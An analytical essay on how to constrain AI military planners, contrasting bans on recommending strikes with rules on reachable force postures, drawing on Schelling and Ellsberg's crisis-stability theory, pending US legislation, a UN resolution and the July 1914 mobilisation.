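# Banning actions or limiting reachable situations: constraints on AI military planners

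## Actions, situations and the incentive to strike first

Military staffs have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) to help plan operations. An AI planner is any system that proposes sequences of military moves to reach a stated goal, whether or not people approve each move. The most obvious way to make such a system safe is to forbid it from recommending certain actions, above all a first strike.

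A planner that never recommends a strike can still recommend dispersing bombers to more airfields, raising missile readiness and moving strike aircraft closer to the opponent. Each of these steps has ordinary defensive uses, but an opponent that sees them all happen at once may conclude that an attack is coming and that it would do better to attack first.

The alternatives to banning actions are rules about where a plan may lead. Such rules can limit the situations a plan may reach, require it to keep later choices open (including the choice to stand down), or penalize it for the size of its effects. Most of the technical work on them comes from control engineering and machine learning. Nuclear strategists had already explained in the late 1950s how a situation can become dangerous before anyone has done anything forbidden.

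### What AI planners do now, and what people propose

Published accounts of current military AI use mostly describe staff work and targeting. In *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, Denzel (2026), a Marine Corps planner at US Forces Japan, reports that the staff there used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet in live campaign planning, largely on classified networks and through the Maven Smart System, a military decision-support platform. The model summarised, drafted and reframed text. It could produce any number of orderly accounts of the headquarters' purpose, but each broke down somewhere, and the planners learned most from those failures. The commander still set priorities. But Denzel has also seen staffs treat a coherent AI recommendation as if it were a decision, which suggests that human approval of each step may be a weaker safeguard than it sounds.

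Maven has spread fast. By early 2026, every US combatant command (the headquarters that run operations in a region or for a function) held licences, according to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026). Its best-documented use is targeting, where 20 people in one Army corps did work that had taken 2,000 in Iraq in 2003. A newer tool, Agent Network, runs software agents that scan intelligence continuously and offer commanders options within seconds. It does not select or strike targets by itself, according to *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, a 2026 press release from the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense). But adoption is uneven, and *Automating the Action Officer* (Canter, 2026) finds little sign of an automation revolution among the Pentagon's staff officers.

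Most systems built for planning itself are prototypes. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for commercial technology, gave the company Scale AI a contract for Thunderforge, which combines language models with simulations and wargames. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe would get it first. Defense One (2025) listed its intended uses as campaign development, theatre-wide resource allocation and strategic assessment. Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* describes how the Indo-Pacific command later prepared to use it in a headquarters exercise against a simulated enemy. The Army also has an experimental tool, COA-GPT, which generates and compares courses of action. The Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026)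 covers its trial at a large exercise in California in July 2026.

Advice on allocating forces across a theatre is already close to advice on posture, meaning where forces are, how ready they are and how exposed they are at a given moment. Two military fellows at Harvard, Rich Farnell and Kira Coffey, suggested in the Belfer Center's *AI's New Frontier in War Planning* (2024) that AI agents could recommend force postures to planners. After a 2021 experiment, General Glen VanHerck, then head of US Northern Command, said in The War Zone's *The Pentagon Is Experimenting With Using Artificial Intelligence* that machine warning of an opponent's moves, days ahead, would leave time to posture forces and so "create deterrence options". The AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued in January includes a project to move deterrence from "static postures" to "dynamic pressure".

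So, on the public record, a planner that recommends dispersals and alerts is still mainly a proposal. It has official backing, though, and its backers want to use it to influence an opponent's calculations. The Atlantic Council's *Information Fires* (2026) argues that commanders need AI tools to measure deterrence and inform decisions on force posture. It also cites research suggesting that US operations around Taiwan may be reinforcing Beijing's narrative of American encirclement. A tool that scored only the deterrent effect of such operations would miss that drawback.

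### Rules about actions and rules about situations

Engineers describe a planning problem in terms of states, actions and policies. A state is everything about the present situation that affects what can happen next. An action is a step that changes the state. A policy is a rule that picks an action for each state the planner might encounter. For a military planner, the state includes its own side's posture and the opponent's posture and beliefs. Nobody on the planner's side can observe those beliefs directly.

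Suppose someone with £1,000 in a bank account and no overdraft adopts the rule "no single purchase above £300". This is an action-level prohibition, or action ban, which forbids particular actions and applies to each one separately. Four purchases of £290 would each comply with the rule, but together they would cost £1,160, which is £160 more than the account holds.

A state constraint forbids certain situations, whatever actions led to them. In this example, it would be "the balance may never fall below zero". This rule would block the fourth purchase, even though it is identical to the first.

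The owner is still exposed. After three purchases £130 remains, which the state constraint permits, and then the boiler breaks and the repair costs £400. A reachability constraint also forbids situations from which one can no longer reliably avoid a forbidden one. If one repair of up to £400 may come before the next payday, the balance has to stay at £400 or more until then, and the third purchase is out as well. The balances from £400 upwards form the safe set: the situations from which the owner can always stay out of the forbidden ones, whatever outside events occur. (Finding the safe set for anything more complicated than a bank account takes real computation.)

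The bank account is an easy case because everyone agrees on which situation is forbidden. A military planner needs some theory of which postures give an opponent a reason to attack.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first, even when it fears war. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, applies the term to crises in which fear of an imminent nuclear attack gives neither government a reason, real or imagined, to launch its own weapons first. This fear matters because a government that does not want war may still prefer starting one to being attacked first.

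The economist Thomas Schelling worked out the theory in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), where he asked whether two rational sides could be driven to attack by their fear of each other's fear. For example, suppose a householder meets a burglar downstairs and both are armed. Even if neither wants to shoot, each may do so because the other may be about to shoot for the same reason.

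Schelling's model in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980; first published 1960) assigns peace a value of 1, a simultaneous attack 0, a successful surprise attack *h*, and suffering one −*h*. If *h* is below 1, peace is better than even a successful surprise attack. If each side believes the other will attack irrationally with probability *P*, waiting is worth (1 − *P*) − *Ph* and attacking is worth (1 − *P*)*h*, so waiting is better if *P* is below 1 − *h*. If *h* is 0.5, for example, peace holds until *P* reaches one half. Past that point one side prefers to attack, and since the other knows this, both attack.

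Suspicion spirals less in this model than one might expect, because extra layers of it (he thinks that I think that he thinks) add nothing. Somebody attacks if the basic probability is high enough, and otherwise everyone can see that it is too low.

Schelling got a real spiral only by letting fear change how *likely* each side is to attack, as it does with two nervous people holding guns. Governments can behave the same way even when they aren't nervous, because their warning systems make mistakes. A radar crew may mistake a seagull for a bomber, or the reverse. A government that thinks an attack is more likely will demand less evidence before it responds, so it will more often attack because of a false alarm. That makes the other side less safe, so it demands less evidence too. Whether this process stabilizes or escalates depends on how strongly each side responds to the other.

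Exposed forces make all this worse. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling (1960) starts from the premise that wars are caused by decisions, not accidents, and asks what puts a decision-maker in a hurry. If a force can survive an attack, its owner has time to check whether an alarm is real, but if it can survive only by launching within fifteen minutes, the owner must choose between risking a war by mistake and risking the loss of the means to retaliate. This incentive to use forces before an attack destroys them is called use-it-or-lose-it pressure. It also affects the opponent, who has reason to hurry if they know the other side is in a hurry.

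Schelling also described the opponent's decision in words. It depends on how much he would lose in a war he starts, how much more he would lose in a war he fails to start in time, and how likely war is to come regardless. In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), Daniel Ellsberg, then at the RAND Corporation, turned these considerations into a threshold he called the "critical risk", the probability of being attacked at which a side becomes indifferent between waiting and striking.

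critical risk = (value of no war − value of striking first) ÷ (value of no war − value of being struck first)

If a side loses nothing when there is no war, L1 when it strikes first and L2 when the other side does, its critical risk is L1 ÷ L2. It has reason to strike once it puts the probability of being attacked, *p*, above this ratio, because its expected loss from waiting, *p* × L2, then exceeds L1.

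Ellsberg applied the formula to the then-current debate over placing exposed, slow-reacting American missiles in Europe. Supporters usually argued that any extra missile would increase Soviet losses if the Soviet Union attacked. Ellsberg thought this effect was small, since a well-planned attack would destroy the missiles on the ground. But if the United States struck first, the missiles would work, and the Soviet Union would lose far more. The deployment therefore lowers the Soviet critical risk. It may also raise the Soviet estimate of *p*, because the Americans have more to gain by going first. As a result, a deployment intended only to deter a Soviet attack can make one more likely.

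Acton quotes critics, among them Albert Wohlstetter, who objected that states do not go to war mainly because they misunderstand who is about to attack. Acton agrees that politics drives most conflict and that the models left out misperception, bad advice and panic, which are hard to quantify. RAND's later first-strike stability index belongs to this quantitative tradition. A narrower claim survives the objections: if relations have already broken down for some other reason, it is much better that nobody feels pushed to shoot first. This is also the claim that matters for a planner's rules, because posture is the part of the problem the planner advises on.

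### Why dispersal both calms and alarms

Dispersal means spreading forces over more sites so that one attack destroys fewer of them. Bombers spread over thirty airfields are a less attractive target than the same bombers crowded onto three bases, and an attacker has to expect retaliation from the survivors. In Ellsberg's terms, this worsens the opponent's outcome from striking first and raises the critical risk. Ellsberg favoured measures of this general type, such as missile submarines, airborne alert and mobile missiles, because they protect a retaliatory force without adding much to its power to strike first.

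A second calming effect comes from the owner's own confidence. Critics called keeping American bombers in the air provocative. Schelling replied that it also tended to have the opposite effect, because Americans who trusted their ability to retaliate would be less likely to strike first, so the Russians could be less nervous too.

A government may disperse its bombers because it fears an attack, or because it is about to attack and expects retaliation, and the two cases look much the same from outside. Acton warns that dispersal and alerting (raising the readiness of forces so that they can act sooner) may send escalatory signals that a decision-maker did not intend. Dispersing mobile forces can also make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely, especially where leaders have delegated launch authority in advance. Acton recounts that in August 1978, two Soviet missile submarines came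 unusually close to the US East Coast, and the United States raised the alert level at five bomber bases and then dispersed aircraft from them. The Americans did this to protect the aircraft, but anyone in Moscow who did not know the reason would have seen nuclear bombers leaving their bases.

Which effect is stronger probably depends on what else is happening. Dispersal may pass for an exercise in a quiet month, but it looks like another step toward an attack if missiles go on alert the same week.

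### A small example

The following case is invented, and its numbers estimate nothing about any real country. Blue uses an AI planner, and the planner's rules forbid only one recommendation, a strike on Red. Three other steps are open to it:

- D: disperse Blue's bombers
- A: raise Blue's missiles to launch-ready alert
- F: send Blue's strike forces forward

Red assigns probability *p* to a Blue attack. Red loses L1 if it strikes first and L2 if Blue does, so it has reason to strike when *p* × L2 exceeds L1. At baseline, *p* is 0.05, L1 is 60 and L2 is 80. D adds 0.15 to *p* and A adds 0.20. F adds 0.15 and also raises L2 to 120, because forces close to Red would do more damage in a Blue first strike (Ellsberg's point about the missiles in Europe). L1 stays at 60.

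| Steps taken | *p* | L2 | *p* × L2 | Does Red have reason to strike (above 60)? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.05 | 80 | 4 | No |
| D | 0.20 | 80 | 16 | No |
| A | 0.25 | 80 | 20 | No |
| F | 0.20 | 120 | 24 | No |
| D and A | 0.40 | 80 | 32 | No |
| D and F | 0.35 | 120 | 42 | No |
| A and F | 0.40 | 120 | 48 | No |
| D, A and F | 0.55 | 120 | 66 | Yes |

Each step is stable on its own, and so is each pair, but all three together are unstable. The three steps raise Red's fear, *p*, from 0.05 to 0.55 and lower the level of fear at which Red has reason to strike from 0.75 (60 ÷ 80) to 0.50 (60 ÷ 120). Neither change would be enough by itself. With L2 still at 80, for example, a *p* of 0.55 gives only 44, short of the 60 needed.

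The final number is the same whatever order Blue takes the steps in, so the last step is the one that crosses the threshold. If that step is dispersal, Blue gives Red its reason to strike by making the most defensive of the three moves.

Blue could add a ban on any one of D, A and F to its list. This would work, since no pair gets above 48. But a ban on dispersal removes four of the eight postures to eliminate one, and it keeps Blue's bombers on their bases in the crisis where Blue would most want to protect them. A state constraint that forbids only the bottom row leaves the other seven postures available.

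The example is crude, and it overstates the danger in one way and understates it in another. It counts only the alarming effect of dispersal. If D also raised L1, because Red would face more surviving bombers after a first strike, then an increase of more than 6 would make the full posture stable. But the example also simply adds up the increments to *p*, with no spiral of the kind that Schelling found in warning systems. Blue can also only guess at *p*, because it is a belief held by Red's leaders. If Blue underestimated it by 0.06, it would calculate 58.8 for the bottom row and judge that posture safe.

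Some of the stable rows also have only a small margin. With A and F in place, an outside event such as a false alarm would give Red reason to strike if it added slightly more than 0.10 to *p*, even without any further move by Blue. Blue could try to stand down first, but Schelling saw a difficulty there as well. When both sides are on extraordinary alert, each deters the other, and each is well placed to attack if the other relaxes too early. One side has to take that risk by standing down first, unless the two have worked out a way to stand down together.

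## Laws and resolutions against AI nuclear launch decisions

Blue's planner in the example follows one rule, never to recommend a strike on Red, and legislators have been writing similar rules. Members of the US Congress have tried since at least 2023 to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions, but only one of their measures has become law so far, and it doesn't prohibit anything. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly went further and demanded human control over nuclear command systems as a whole.

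### The law in force

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act each year to set military policy and authorise the Pentagon's spending. Section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 act concerns AI and nuclear deterrence. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, in the AGORA archive of AI laws and policies, reproduces the section's two short parts.

The first part is a "sense of Congress", a nonbinding opinion. In it, Congress welcomes the use of AI to protect strategic communications and early-warning networks and to make planning more efficient, but asks for particular care that AI does not expose the country's most critical strategic assets. The second part states a policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

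That principle applies once the president has decided. Dispersing bombers (D), putting missiles on launch-ready alert (A) and sending strike forces forward (F) all come before that decision. A planner could recommend all three in one morning and still comply with the policy.

### The Senate committee's draft for fiscal 2027

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal 2027 act on 10 June 2026. The draft would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). One senator and three House members, from both parties, sought such a ban in 2023.

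How much this would forbid depends on what it means to use AI "for" a decision. A narrow reading bars AI only from making the decision, while a broad one also bars it from advising, which is almost exactly Blue's rule. Neither reading covers D, A or F, because none of them is a decision to launch.

The rest of the committee's framework builds on Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's existing policy on autonomy in weapon systems. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Arms Control Association notes that this phrase has never had a clear definition. The draft would add that operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and that the system must keep records of how it selected targets. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the draft would also ban lethal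 force without that human judgment. But the committee also wants the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

All of this suits weapons better than planners. The committee took most of its text from the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill that Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced in the U.S. Senate, and that bill shows what reviewers would look for. It sorts systems by the harm they could do if they "fail to act as designed". Reviewers would check, for example, whether a system completes its engagements within the time and area its commander intended. A planner that recommended D, A and F would be working as designed. The launch ban would still apply to a headquarters planner, but the bill probably exempts such a planner from review, because it exempts systems "that are not weapon systems". The drafting is muddled, though, since this exemption appears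 in a list of types of autonomous weapon.

The bill also requires new testing after changes to a "state transition matrix", but the states are the machine's own operating modes, so this is not a rule about situations. Reporting on the directive has the same focus on weapons. DefenseScoop described a proposal to require the Pentagon to tell Congress which lethal autonomous weapons it had approved, exempted from review or rejected. That list would not include a planner that only gives advice.

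The committee's text, including the launch ban, is not law. The committee sent its bill to the full Senate on 15 June as S. 4784 (Bill Sponsor, *Senate Bill 4784*, 2026). In mid-July Senate Democrats blocked it in protest at the war in Iran. The House passed its own version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, after adopting a rule to attach a disputed voting law to it (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026). A day later the Senate's leaders withdrew the motion to take up their bill, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50. In mid-October Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026) still compared a House bill with a Senate text that only the committee had passed. On 22 October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to write AI safeguards into the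 act.

### Bills that start earlier than the launch

Some members of Congress want to restrict the use of AI before the launch decision. Section 6 of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, dated 2 June, would forbid the Pentagon to use AI to select targets for a nuclear weapon or to execute a launch or detonation (U.S. Senate, 2026). The committee left the targeting ban out of its own draft.

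A targeting ban might restrict step A. If putting missiles on alert includes assigning them targets, AI could not assign those targets. It could still recommend the alert, because section 4 lets AI make recommendations as long as an accountable person makes the decisions on the use of force.

Another part of the bill, which may matter more for planners, would require the Pentagon to designate certain AI uses as "high-consequence", including decision support in time-sensitive operations. An official at least as senior as an Under Secretary of Defense or the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have to approve each such application in writing before its first operational use, after realistic testing and a review of its known failure modes. A well-briefed official could insist on testing whether the planner's separate recommendations together give Red a reason to strike, but the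 bill doesn't require that test. It mentions "unintended escalation" in its rules for petitions to field autonomous weapons that it would otherwise ban.

Elissa Slotkin's bill is narrower. According to the summary in CongressDocket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*, it would prohibit using AI "to execute the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". A system that advised the president to launch but left the launch itself to people would seem to comply. The Secretary of Defense could waive the bill's separate rule on autonomous weapons for a year at a time, but not the nuclear rule.

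The *HALO Act* (2026), Adam Schiff's bill in the U.S. Senate, has the wording closest to planning. Its safety requirements cover AI that recommends "courses of action" in support of decisions on the use of force, which is a fair description of what a planner does. But they apply only when the AI is part of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon system. The bill would also bar the Pentagon from removing people from decisions on using nuclear weapons, according to MeriTalk.

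The *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would require human oversight or approval whenever the military uses an AI-enabled weapon for an intentionally lethal purpose. Two Democrats and a Republican introduced it on 17 July. For the first five years, commanders would also have to check AI-generated targets against a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The oversight requirement would not apply to moving a bomber to another airfield, because the move itself is not intended to kill anyone.

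| Text | Status | What it rules out for AI | Effect on D, A and F |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Section 1638 | Law | Nothing specific (it states a policy) | None |
| Senate committee draft | Draft | Use for the decision to launch or detonate | None |
| Slotkin bill | Bill | Executing a launch or detonation | None |
| Gillibrand bill | Bill | Selecting nuclear targets, executing a launch or detonation | All three stay open, but people would have to choose any nuclear targets |
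| Schiff bill | Bill | Replacing people in decisions on nuclear use | None, unless the planner is part of a weapon system |
| House bill | Bill | Intentionally lethal use of AI weapons without human oversight | None |

Congress can write rules about posture. Section 1235 of the same Senate defence bill would block funds for cutting US forces in South Korea below 28,500 until 60 days after the Secretary of Defense certifies that the cut serves the national interest and that allies have been consulted. This works much like a state constraint, because it applies to any order, or series of small orders, that would take the total below that number. Section 1229 would require the commander of US forces in Europe to assess the risks of the posture changes made there since 20 January 2025.

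Both sections are about whether the United States and its allies would still be strong enough. Neither concerns AI or requires anyone to consider whether a build-up might frighten an opponent into striking first. Still, the South Korean floor shows that a legislature can limit an overall situation without listing the orders that might lead to it.

### The UN demand for control over whole command systems

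The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), on 1 December 2025. It demands that "human control and oversight" continue over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI. These systems run all the time, not only during a launch, and RSIS, a research institute in Singapore, says their functions include planning, force management, situational awareness, decision-making and the execution of commands.

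Under that definition, the demand covers a planner that advises on missile alerts, so it covers step A. It also covers D if the bombers belong to the nuclear force. Whether it covers F is less clear, because strike aircraft with only conventional weapons might fall outside a nuclear command system. In the example, F does the most to bring Red to its threshold.

But the Assembly demands human control over these systems and does not limit what people may do with them. Blue's leaders could supervise the planner closely, understand each recommendation and still order all three steps, which would give Red reason to strike. On national policies, the Assembly again focuses on launch decisions, urging nuclear-armed states to affirm that their command systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

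The Assembly addresses the problem more directly in the preamble, where it expresses concern that AI could distort the setting in which leaders decide and shorten their time to respond, which creates use-it-or-lose-it pressure. The preamble also quotes two national commitments. China and the United States affirmed in November 2024 that people would control "the decision to use nuclear weapons". France and Britain promise human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". The French and British wording is much broader, since an AI recommendation to raise an alert could well count as informing a decision, but it too leaves people free to accept the recommendation.

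The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the nine against as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution, which is not legally binding. RSIS reports that Russia thought the nuclear-armed states should discuss the issue among themselves first, while France, Britain and the United States objected that the text left out AI's possible benefits for command systems. Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025) reports that, on a companion resolution about military AI in general, the US delegation warned against a "global governance regime" for the technology.

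Three of the states that voted no had therefore already endorsed human control in words that the resolution quotes. They were willing to promise to keep people in charge of nuclear decisions, but not to accept the Assembly's broader demand. They would presumably find a limit on alerts or deployments even harder to accept.

### Why approving each order is not enough

Most of these texts rely on a person to catch the machine's errors, and the usual worry is that the person will not really check. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy report on military AI, warns that an operator without at least a few seconds to think can rubber-stamp whatever the system proposes. Denzel's staff officers worked at a slower pace but had the same problem, treating a coherent recommendation as if it were a decision.

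More time would help with that, but it doesn't help an officer who is considering only one step. Suppose three commanders each receive one recommendation on the same quiet morning. Red has reason to strike if its expected loss from waiting (*p* × L2) exceeds 60, and that loss is now 4. The bomber commander finds that D would raise it to 16, the missile commander that A would raise it to 20, and the third commander that F would raise it to 24. Each figure is well below 60, so all three reasonably approve, but the three steps together raise the loss to 66, above Red's threshold.

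Even a supervisor who added up the three assessments would probably miss the danger. The separate increases of 12, 16 and 20, added to the starting value of 4, make 52, which is still under 60. The interaction between the steps adds another 14 points, which don't appear when each step is measured against the quiet baseline. F raises Red's loss if Blue strikes first from 80 to 120, and this gives more weight to the fear that D and A create.

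Approval in sequence gives a better chance. If A and F are already in place, the officer considering D can start from the current posture, at 48, and see that D would take it to 66. To do this, the officer needs to know what the other two commands have done and to have an estimate of what Red believes. The officer also needs the authority to refuse a purely protective step because of someone else's moves, which amounts to enforcing a state constraint by hand.

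Gillibrand's bill would give the accountable decision-maker some of what this requires, including information on the basis for significant AI outputs and the power to override them. But the basis for recommending D is that it makes the bombers safer, which is true, so the approver also has to ask about the whole posture. A planner could make this easier by submitting its steps together, with their combined effect described on the first page. That would only partly work in a real crisis, because the recommendations would come days apart as events unfolded.

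### The case for banning actions

Launch bans are meant to stop a machine from starting a nuclear war, whether through a malfunction, a false alarm or a bad inference, and banning the act is the natural rule for that. It would be unfair to judge them only by a problem they were not meant to solve. Supporters can also point to several practical advantages that such bans have over any rule about situations.

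A launch is a definite event, so commanders, programmers and judges can all tell when one has happened. Lawyers would find it much harder to agree on what counts as "crisis instability." A ban on AI launch decisions is also easy to check, because an auditor can mark each recommendation in the planner's logs as allowed or forbidden without knowing what other military commands were doing or what the intelligence showed.

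Action bans such as "never recommend a strike" need no model of the opponent either. They forbid the same actions whatever Red believes, so a small error in Blue's estimate of *p* would not change them. Anyone who wants a different answer can also dispute a rule that depends on such an estimate. For example, a commander who wants to send forces forward could find an analyst who thinks Red is calm.

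Commanders probably care most about the last advantage, which is that under a launch ban they always stay free to protect their forces. By contrast, the ban on the full posture in the example forbids D if A and F come first, so Blue must leave its bombers exposed when they are in most danger. Blue could pull its strike forces back and then disperse, which would bring the figure down to 32, but that takes time.

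The objection about combined steps doesn't make narrow bans any less clear. The broader wording, "appropriate levels of human judgment", was always as vague as any rule about posture. Checking each order can still find forbidden acts, but an auditor could examine D, A and F correctly, find no violation, and learn nothing about whether Red now had reason to strike.

The other two advantages have drawbacks. A rule that ignores the opponent's beliefs is unaffected by errors about them, but it also cannot respond when those beliefs become dangerous. The freedom to protect forces is useful for each step considered separately, but it also lets Blue reach the bottom row of the table. Keeping the crisis stable requires giving up some of that freedom in at least one combination of steps.

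How much they have to give up depends on how the rule is written. Blue could keep its launch ban and add a second rule that forbids recommending any one of D, A and F when the other two are already in place. An auditor with an up-to-date record of Blue's own forces could still check each order against this rule. Blue would need a theory of what Red fears to write the rule, but it would not have to re-estimate those fears each time it applied the rule. A limit on troop concentrations works in a similar way. The weakness is that Blue may misjudge which combinations frighten Red, in which case its auditors would be enforcing the wrong rule.

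## Mobilisation in July 1914 and the nuclear alert of October 1962

In the last week of July 1914 the governments of Europe took one military precaution after another, and by 4 August most of the great powers were at war. In October 1962 the United States dispersed its bombers, readied its missiles and kept both at a level of alert it reached at no other time in the Cold War. It stood them down about a month later. A rule that forbids only recommending a strike would have allowed almost every step in both build-ups, so there must be another reason why only one of them ended in war.

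### From the first precautions to the attack

A country mobilised by calling up its reservists and sending them to the frontier by rail. According to the political scientist Stephen Van Evera's 2018 lecture notes, *The Origins of the First World War, Part I*, mobilisation expanded the army to about 2.5 times its peacetime size in Russia and France, and 2.8 times in Germany and Austria-Hungary. A country that mobilised a few days before its neighbour would have a much larger army for those days.

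The crisis began with the murder of the Austrian heir, Archduke Franz Ferdinand, on 28 June. Germany promised to back Austria in a war against Serbia even if Russia, Serbia's protector, intervened. On 23 July Austria gave Serbia two days to accept an ultimatum that it expected Serbia to refuse.

Russian ministers met on 24 and 25 July. They agreed in principle to mobilise against Austria if it attacked Serbia, and ordered preparatory measures that would make later mobilisation faster. The first orders went out at 4 p.m. on the 25th, two hours before Serbia's deadline for answering Austria's ultimatum. Alexander Krivoshein, the agriculture minister, argued that preparations would deter Germany. Others thought war was coming anyway and did not want to start preparing late. France also began preliminary measures on the 25th. Its chief of staff, Joseph Joffre, believed that Germany could mobilise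 in secret, and he later warned the cabinet that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed its response.

These measures meant that Germany could no longer wait. Under the Schlieffen Plan, Germany would leave its eastern border thinly defended, beat France quickly and then turn on Russia. The plan only worked if Russia mobilised slowly. Berlin received its first reports of the Russian measures on 26 July, and by the next afternoon its intelligence board had concluded that they were real.

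Austria could not invade Serbia until about 12 August, but Germany urged it to declare war at once to shut out mediation, and it did so on 28 July. Russia responded on 29 July by ordering a partial mobilisation, against Austria alone. Russia wanted to deter the invasion and to guard against a hidden Austrian build-up in Galicia, on the Russian border, where Austria had mobilised in 1912 without Russian intelligence noticing. The German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, had also said on 27 July that Germany would accept a partial mobilisation, but two days later he told the Russians that it would force Germany to mobilise.

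After the Russian government announced partial mobilisation, its generals explained that they had no plan for it, and that improvising one would disrupt the railways so badly that general mobilisation could not follow. The civilian leaders now thought they had to either mobilise against Germany as well or back down.

At about 3 a.m. on 30 July, German chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg reversed course and pressed Vienna to negotiate, an effort that lasted ten hours. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the General Staff, had already urged mobilisation in a memorandum that German History in Documents reproduces as Moltke (1914), *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*. At 1 p.m. he walked uninvited into a meeting with Bethmann and demanded an end to the peace effort, pointing to Russian and French preparations. An hour later he telegraphed Vienna to urge mobilisation against Russia. He then got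 Bethmann to agree that Germany would decide on its own mobilisation by noon the next day.

Late that afternoon, before anyone in St Petersburg knew any of this, Russia ordered general mobilisation. Its leaders had heard false reports that Germany was already mobilising, and the foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, feared that Germany would use any delay to finish its preparations in secret. He also seems to have thought that Russia could keep its own order quiet, but the next morning the German ambassador arrived at the ministry with one of the red posters calling up reservists.

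At 11:45 a.m. on 31 July, Berlin received reliable confirmation of Russia's general mobilisation. At 1 p.m. it declared an "imminent danger of war", the preliminary stage of German mobilisation. It then gave Russia twelve hours to stop its military measures and asked France whether it would stay neutral. Germany's justification was also defensive: Bethmann warned that if Germany fell behind, East and West Prussia, and perhaps Posen and Silesia, would be at Russia's mercy. But the ultimatum left Russia only hours to undo a mobilisation that its generals had described as all-or-nothing. Russia did not comply, and on 1 August Germany ordered full mobilisation and declared war.

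For Germany, mobilising and attacking were the same operation. The plan sent special units into Luxembourg and Belgium immediately, long before the rest of the army was ready, because the advance on France depended on the railway junction at Liège. German troops needed surprise to take its bridges and tunnels intact. The General Staff kept the Liège attack so secret that Bethmann learned of it only on 31 July. German troops entered Luxembourg on the day of the mobilisation order.

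### Did the plans drive the leaders?

The historian A. J. P. Taylor called the outbreak of war in 1914 "war by timetable", meaning that statesmen were bound by railway schedules and no longer controlled the decision. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Thomas Schelling similarly described railways and army reserves as machinery that was both hard and dangerous to stop once it had started. He attributed the problem to the advantage of being early, which could lead even a government that preferred peace to mobilise before its neighbour.

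Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War*, tested this by asking how much leaders valued a head start and whether they could have gained one. They talked about delay in days and even hours. In practice, governments detected most of each other's secret measures within 6 to 18 hours and responded within one or two days, so moving first could gain at most two to four days. Most leaders thought that was enough to matter, and they tried to hide four of the five moves that Van Evera examines. He concludes that the war was "in some modest measure preemptive".

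He is more sceptical about the timetables. Germany seems to have decided to attack when it learned of Russia's *partial* mobilisation, so Russia's lack of a workable partial plan probably did not make the difference. When the Kaiser asked whether the army could go east against Russia alone, Moltke said it could not, but many historians think he overstated the difficulty, and the Russian generals may have done the same. Staffs had not prepared the options they thought unwise, and then reported that those options did not exist.

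Van Evera traces all this to a mistaken belief that attackers had the advantage. Machine guns, barbed wire and railways had made defence much stronger, but the French general Ferdinand Foch claimed to prove the opposite. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and each man fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If every man has a rifle that fires ten times a minute, the difference grows to 10,000. The arithmetic is right, but it leaves out that the defenders are in trenches and the attackers are walking towards them. An AI planner that learned from the doctrine of its day could easily inherit this kind of error, and it would then recommend haste for reasons that looked sound to everyone who checked them.

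The historian Marc Trachtenberg assigns the leaders more responsibility. In his essay for the forum *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), he argues that the Russians knew their measures of 24 and 25 July were risky, since otherwise they would have had no reason to hide them. A Russian document of 1912 had recommended using diplomacy to lull the enemy while preparations went ahead. On 30 July the French advised Russia to claim that it was slowing its preparations for the sake of peace while continuing them.

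Trachtenberg also objects to the idea that military pressure stopped a peaceful settlement that was otherwise on its way. He argues that nobody worked seriously on the terms of a settlement until military measures made war look likely. On this view, Russia's partial mobilisation convinced Bethmann that the Russians were not bluffing, which led him to send his 3 a.m. telegrams. But the same measures also strengthened the argument that Germany should fight now, before Russia grew stronger. Trachtenberg thinks either effect could have prevailed.

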